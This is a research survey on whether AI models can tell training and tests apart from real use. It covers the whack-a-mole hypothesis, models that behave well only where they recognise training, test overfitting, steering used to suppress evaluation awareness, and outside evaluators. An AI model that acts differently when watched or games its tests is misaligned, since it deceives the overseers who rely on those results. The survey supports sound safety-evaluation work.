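A model can behave differently in training and in real use only if it can tell them apart. It might use general knowledge of how companies train AI, or information that training itself has left in its weights.

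In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found direct evidence that training leaves such traces. They fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on facts about famous people in six successive stages, with different people in each stage. They replaced the names with meaningless aliases, so the stage could not be inferred from the text. Afterwards, the model's average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could tell people in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the probe's training.

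The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes through the data from all six stages, shuffled together. This training did not reward keeping the old distinction, but a new probe could still detect it with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the data was shuffled from the start, probes did no better than guessing.

In a two-stage version, the model also learned to say which stage an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time for aliases it had not been trained to classify. Its activations separated aliases it had seen in training from ones it had never seen, which is closer to what a model would need to distinguish training from real use.

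These models were small and the data were artificial, and there is no evidence that the models used the information without being trained to. The information was also much weaker for individual examples. When both stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them, probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed even that weak signal. Still, the main result suggests that training does not reliably remove a distinction just because it has stopped being useful. A model that learned to tell two graders apart might keep that ability after the developers fixed the one that made mistakes.

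What a model has learned about a source can also change how it learns from that source later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed this in a three-step experiment with another set of aliases for famous people.

1. They trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases, together with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
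2. They trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, using both tags. All of these definitions were correct, and the data contained no questions about the new aliases.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the new alias had come with the tag that was reliable earlier. Nothing in the second step rewarded this, and the model fitted both kinds of definition equally well. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, without the explicit trial steps that methods like MLDG use.

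The effect was small but appeared consistently in several language models and in an image network. It was stronger in larger models, becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters. Agreement between gradients, which MLDG explicitly rewards, may partly explain the effect. After the first step, the gradient for a new definition agreed better with the gradients for questions about the same alias if the definition had the reliable tag.

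One result doesn't fit this neatly. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, and they are unsure why. They also used only toy datasets.

If the effect occurs in ordinary training, it could matter for staged safety scenarios that share a recognisable style. If the behaviour they teach rarely helps the model make predictions or earn reward elsewhere in training, the model might draw narrower lessons from later examples in that style. No experiment has tested this, and the tags in the study were much more regular than the style of real training data.

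### The whack-a-mole hypothesis

When a model behaves badly on some kind of task, developers often add similar tasks to its training, and its behaviour on them improves. The whack-a-mole hypothesis is that the model may only learn to recognise these tasks as part of training. It would then behave well on them, while its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. Each fix would appear to work until the next shift, when the bad behaviour would return.

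Some researchers worry that a capable model might deliberately resist training to protect its goals, but the hypothesis doesn't require intent. It remains unconfirmed, and the demonstrations so far come from models that researchers built to behave this way.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest examples. The team, which includes the researcher who set out the hypothesis, fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters in equal proportion. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The same school-level science questions appear under both labels.

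They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labelled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on these questions and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, because the model had started answering as Alice almost every time. The original model had scored 65.1% before any of this training, so the reward had mainly selected a character, and the model had learned little about science. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

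A further experiment imitated online training, in which developers regularly train a model on its most recent real tasks. This helps training cover users' tasks, but the training examples are always older than the next task. A task's date can also be apparent from details such as the software versions it mentions. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and built a mixture of three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Rewarding correct answers for 2025, and then for 2026, improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

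That last result was almost inevitable, because none of the characters answered questions from 2027, so training had no good behaviour for that year to select. A more informative experiment would include a character who answers in every year and test whether training favours that character over the one who stops at 2026.

The paper's mathematical model suggests what might happen. It treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and lets training change only their shares. Let $w_i$ be the share of policy $i$, $r_i$ its average reward in training, and $\bar r$ the average reward of the whole mixture. The shares are proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

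$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn less than the highest reward gradually disappear. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share grows faster. In the made-up example below, the first two policies earn 1 in training and the third earns 0.

| Policy | Share at the start | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Good everywhere | 20% | 14% |
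| Good only in training settings | 40% | 84% |
| Bad everywhere | 40% | 2% |

Measured behaviour in training improves from 60% good to 98% good, but the share of the policy that is good everywhere shrinks. If the first two policies swapped starting shares, that policy would grow from 40% to 84%. So when two policies earn the same reward, the model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can determine which one becomes more common. This gives developers a reason to teach good values early, as *Model Spec Midtraining* does.

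In a real network, unlike a mixture of fixed policies, training can change a behaviour itself as well as how often it appears, and the change can carry over to other settings. Dubiński and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful chats. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on a single mixture with 90% insecure code.

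The chats contained no such instruction, so if they had only updated the model's picture of what training contains, its behaviour under the instruction should hardly have changed. It did change, which counts against the hypothesis as a complete account of what training does. But some conditional misbehaviour survived, mostly on two of the eight questions, and the standard questions would have missed nearly all of it. A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore remains possible, in which each repair carries over to other settings but less fully than developers would expect from their tests.

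### Training hardest just after a shift

One proposal for making training favour good behaviour everywhere is to deliberately change the mix of training tasks from time to time, then apply extra training to the tasks immediately after each change. Nobody has tested this.

The idea relies on a delay between a change in the training tasks and the model learning that the new tasks are part of training. During this delay, a model that behaves well only in familiar training settings should behave worse on the new tasks and lose reward, while a model that behaves well everywhere should not. After it, both would earn the same reward, and the training score would no longer distinguish them.

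The extra weight could matter a lot. Suppose the mix changes every 10,000 training steps, and a model needs 100 steps to start treating the new tasks as training. The two kinds of model then differ in only 1% of steps. If developers give those 100 steps 20 times the usual weight, the steps make up about 17% of the total weight. The experiments with the mouse in the maze showed how much that share can matter.

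The proposal needs a trustworthy grader for the new tasks from the first step. If the grader misses shortcuts, the extra weight will reinforce them. The changes also have to differ from one another, or a model could learn that a certain kind of novelty is a sign of training. A model that immediately recognises every new task as training would do no worse after a change, so the method would put no pressure on it.

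## How to measure generalisation when training has seen the test

Training on near copies of a test spoils it as a measure of generalisation. A test can also gradually become less reliable when developers use its scores to decide which model to keep, even if no model ever trains on it.

### How choosing wears out a test

Suppose a team trains 50 equally good variants of a model, each of which would answer 80% of an endless supply of test questions correctly. The test has 400 questions, so the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points, and the scores scatter around 80% by about that much. The team keeps the variant with the highest score.

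The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean. With a mean of 80% and a standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring model will therefore score about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points too high, and will score about 80% on new questions.

| Variants compared | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
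| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Most of the tuning to a test happens in the first few comparisons, so a team that has compared 10 variants on it is not much safer than one that has compared 50.

This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. But the variants all answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score without affecting which variant scores highest. If half the variance in the errors is common to all the variants, choosing the best of 50 adds about 3.2 points instead of 4.5.

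Testing on new questions of the same kind removes the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a variant that happens to suit that kind of test. Suppose the 50 variants are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit this kind of test, and that this difference has a standard deviation of also 2 points. The winner now scores about 6.4 points above average. It keeps about 3.2 of those points on new questions of the same kind, but loses them on a different kind of test.

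This matters for *Teaching Claude Why*, where honeypot scores helped determine the choice of training data. The fall in misbehaviour was much too large to be luck, but it is harder to rule out that the training data was fitted to the honeypots. The improvement on the separate, held-out assessment is therefore better evidence.

### Does passing one unfamiliar test predict passing another?

If OOD performance were a single general quality, any unused OOD test could replace an overused one. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM) on up to 128 examples from one of two large datasets, MNLI or SNLI, and tested each model on seven other datasets at many points during fine-tuning.

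A model that is improving tends to do better on everything, so a plain correlation between two tests would mostly reflect overall progress. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve for each test that predicted the model's score from its in-domain score at the same point in training. If a model scores 74% on one test where the curve predicts 70%, and 57% on another where the curve predicts 60%, the residuals are +4 and −3 points. Correlating these residuals over the whole run shows whether a model that does better than predicted on one test also does so on the other.

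Performance on one out-of-distribution test was not consistently related to performance on another. Among models fine-tuned on MNLI, the correlation between RTE, a general inference test, and PAWS, which uses sentences with scrambled words, was 0.56 for SmolLM 3B and 0.29 for OLMo2 32B, but −0.99 for OLMo2 7B. Larger models did not have stronger correlations. SmolLM, a newer model, had higher average correlations than an OPT model of similar size, although some of its correlations were negative after fine-tuning on SNLI.

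The raw scores also varied widely between tests. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%.

These results cover one task and models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Some of the OPT models barely beat guessing on several tests, so changes in their scores on those tests may have little to do with generalisation. The correlations also compare points within a fine-tuning run. Finished models that did well on one test often did well on others, so a good OOD score is still evidence that a model is good, but it doesn't justify assuming the model will do well under a different shift. The low correlations between alignment tests of OpenAI's models suggest the same caution.

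### What the gap between two domains can hide

Researchers often measure generalisation by the gap between a model's score in the domain it trained on (the source) and its score in a new one (the target). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, provide a good example of why the gap can mislead. Preference tuning trains a model on information about which answers people prefer. They applied five such methods to two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested three shifts:

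- from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles
- from engineering questions to cooking questions
- from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence

For the first two, a language model compared each answer with a human-written one. The score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The table gives some of the summarisation results for Llama.

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap |
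|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human preferences about Reddit summaries | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| GRPO on the same preferences | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| DPO on a stronger model's Reddit summaries | 90.52 | 62.88 | 27.64 |
| DPO on a stronger model's news summaries | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 |

DPO learns directly from a fixed set of preferences, while GRPO has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. The two methods did almost equally well on news, and DPO's gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO specialises too much in its source domain and that GRPO avoids this, but someone who needed news summaries would have little reason to prefer GRPO. With OLMo, GRPO had the larger gap, at 8.3 points compared with about one point at most for DPO.

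The last two rows of the table use pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger teacher model writes answers and training treats them as better than the human originals. Training on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts raised the news score by only 4.8 points, so most of the 20-point gain from the teacher's news summaries came from training on news. This is useful for anyone who needs news summaries, but it makes news part of the training distribution, so the higher score is no longer evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar material.

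The judge also missed a serious side effect. About 10% of the summaries from the model trained on the teacher's news summaries followed a template starting with "The article discusses", whatever the article was about, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. A judge that scores one summary at a time can't detect this repetition. A measure of variety in meaning fell to 0.07–0.08 for methods like DPO, compared with 0.46 for ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.

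Models trained on engineering questions appeared to lose almost no performance on cooking questions. But when the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that treated cooking as engineering, the DPO model's score fell from 61.45% to 57.62%. Part of its apparent generalisation had come from the judge not penalising those answers.

### Tests that can separate improvement from tuning

Since no single test is enough, developers can use several at increasing distances from the training data, as OpenAI did in its study of alignment documents. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time on each of four tests. Training then produces one of two models, with these made-up rates of misbehaviour:

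| Test | Generally improved model | Test-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios from the generator used in training | 3% | 1% |
| The same temptation in a different form | 5% | 12% |
| A different temptation | 7% | 19% |
| Ordinary-looking work | 8% | 20% |

The test-tuned model does better on the nearest test, so a developer who used only that test would pick the wrong model. Using the full set of tests makes the difference obvious, but it can't show why an effect fades on more distant tests, because a weak but general lesson might fade too. The ordering of the tests also depends on human judgement, and a model may treat two scenarios similarly even if they look very different to a person.

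Splitting data by structure instead of at random gives a stronger test of what a model has learned. For example, developers could train a model to predict what programs will do using Python and C++, use Lisp to choose between versions of the model, and save Java for the final test. Success on Java would be good evidence that the model had learned about programs in general, whereas a random split would test it only on languages it had trained on. On SCAN, an invented language of commands, models did very well on a random split but failed badly on new combinations of familiar words.

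Holding out Java may keep it only out of a language model's fine-tuning data, because the model was probably pretrained on plenty of Java. Prior exposure is also hard to check. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting whether their models had already been trained on the test sets, and the results were mostly inconclusive.

A single-use test addresses the selection effect. The team fixes the model and the training method, runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is. If the team changes the training because of that result, the test has become part of development, and the next version needs a new test. Telling developers only whether a model passed would keep a test useful for longer, since they would learn less from each use. But neither secrecy nor single use helps much against a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test.

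To check for that, testers can keep the look of a test but change what it means. They could take the email scenario with Kyle and add an instruction from the company's board to report this kind of misconduct through a named channel. A model that understands the situation should then make the report, while one that has only learned to avoid acting on an executive's secrets will not. Evaluation-Conditioned Training includes a similar control that keeps the labels but shuffles them, which breaks their connection with the answers.

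This can show that a model isn't following a crude rule triggered by the scenario's appearance, but the model may still recognise both versions as tests and work out what each one rewards. Using steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is one imperfect way to check for this.

Tests built from real use don't look staged, at least when testers only have to replay a conversation. To test an agent, they usually have to simulate the files, tools and people it was working with, which makes the test somewhat artificial again. Real use also contains few high-stakes decisions. If a model misbehaves in one real task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test on 1,000 real tasks would therefore probably miss a fault this rare, even though it would reveal common ones.

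### Predicting generalisation without spending a test

If developers could predict how a dataset would change a model, they could reject bad datasets without using up a test. One simple but often unreliable way to predict this is to put samples of the data in the model's prompt and ask it unrelated questions. For example, emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning on a set of examples but not when the same examples are only in the prompt.

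Researchers have therefore tried training a model to make the prediction:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on, say, slightly harmful career advice, and record how it answers questions about money.
2. Show the original model samples of the career advice, and ask it the same questions about money.
3. Train the original to give the answers that the fine-tuned copy gave.

The researchers used 100 areas of advice, half for this training and half for testing it. A language model then rated the harmfulness of the predicted and actual answers from 0 to 100, and they measured the difference between the ratings.

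For a model with 4 billion parameters, the trained predictor beat every baseline, including the same model without the special training and a guess based on fine-tuning results from other pairs of areas. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the guess beat the trained predictor, partly because the small model's predicted levels of harmfulness were off. Its answers after fine-tuning also hardly depended on which area it had trained on, so there was little for a predictor to learn.

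The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model when the data concerned harmless preferences. For instance, a model trained on answers about wanting to be an artist tends to favour creative ways of handling stress. A person could guess most of these links, though. The researchers also wanted to test surprising generalisation, but could not reproduce it in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is therefore still unknown whether the method works for surprising generalisation, where developers would need it most.

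Predictions can also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between datasets. A developer who chose the dataset with the best predicted result out of 50 would be selecting partly for errors in the prediction, just as the team in the first example selected for lucky scores. The developer would still need to check the predicted result with a real test.

Another approach is to examine the model's activations while it answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers to unfamiliar questions would be right. In one of their five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts. They first located the part of the model's activations that carries the result of this comparison in familiar prompts.

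For a new prompt, they copied that part of the activations into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the copied activations reliably made the model repeat its answer to the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was right. The idea is that a model still using the mechanism that worked before is more likely to be correct.

When the currency format changed, the AUROC of a probe trained to detect correct answers fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627, not far above guessing. The model's own confidence reached 0.631, and the transplant method reached 0.856. Across the five tasks, with two kinds of shift each, the transplant method did best in eight of ten cases and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

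This method needs no correct answers for the new prompts, so it could warn developers about a shift before they had a test for it. But it requires knowing the mechanism behind the model's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it had no clear advantage over using the model's confidence, probably because questions on law and algebra share little beyond their format. Nobody yet knows the mechanism by which a model decides not to blackmail someone, so the method can't yet be applied to the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

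### Tests that the developer doesn't control

Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, which is one reason to have outsiders write and run some of the tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access is not enough, partly because models can recognise evaluations.

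In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the six evaluators' findings. In November, OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this pilot appears much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

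Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce can read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs and can run some of its own tests. Even this limited access could help show how closely a model's training resembled its tests, which outsiders can rarely investigate. If a model did well on OpenAI's tests and badly on Transluce's, the transcripts might show whether OpenAI's tests looked more like the training.

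METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model from different stages, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It could therefore check whether behaviour improved together on familiar tests and elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months on related questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.

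Readers may not be able to check the results, because Transluce can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. A similar problem affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of research, not alignment. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

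Outside tests also become less informative if their results feed back into training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve the models. That may make the models safer, but it makes Goodfire's findings less useful as an independent check on the improved models. The same would happen to Transluce's tests if OpenAI later trained on the transcripts, and Transluce's announcement includes no rule against this. Evaluators could protect their tests by sharing their conclusions and keeping the scenarios private, but that will be difficult for Transluce because OpenAI is providing the devices and infrastructure.
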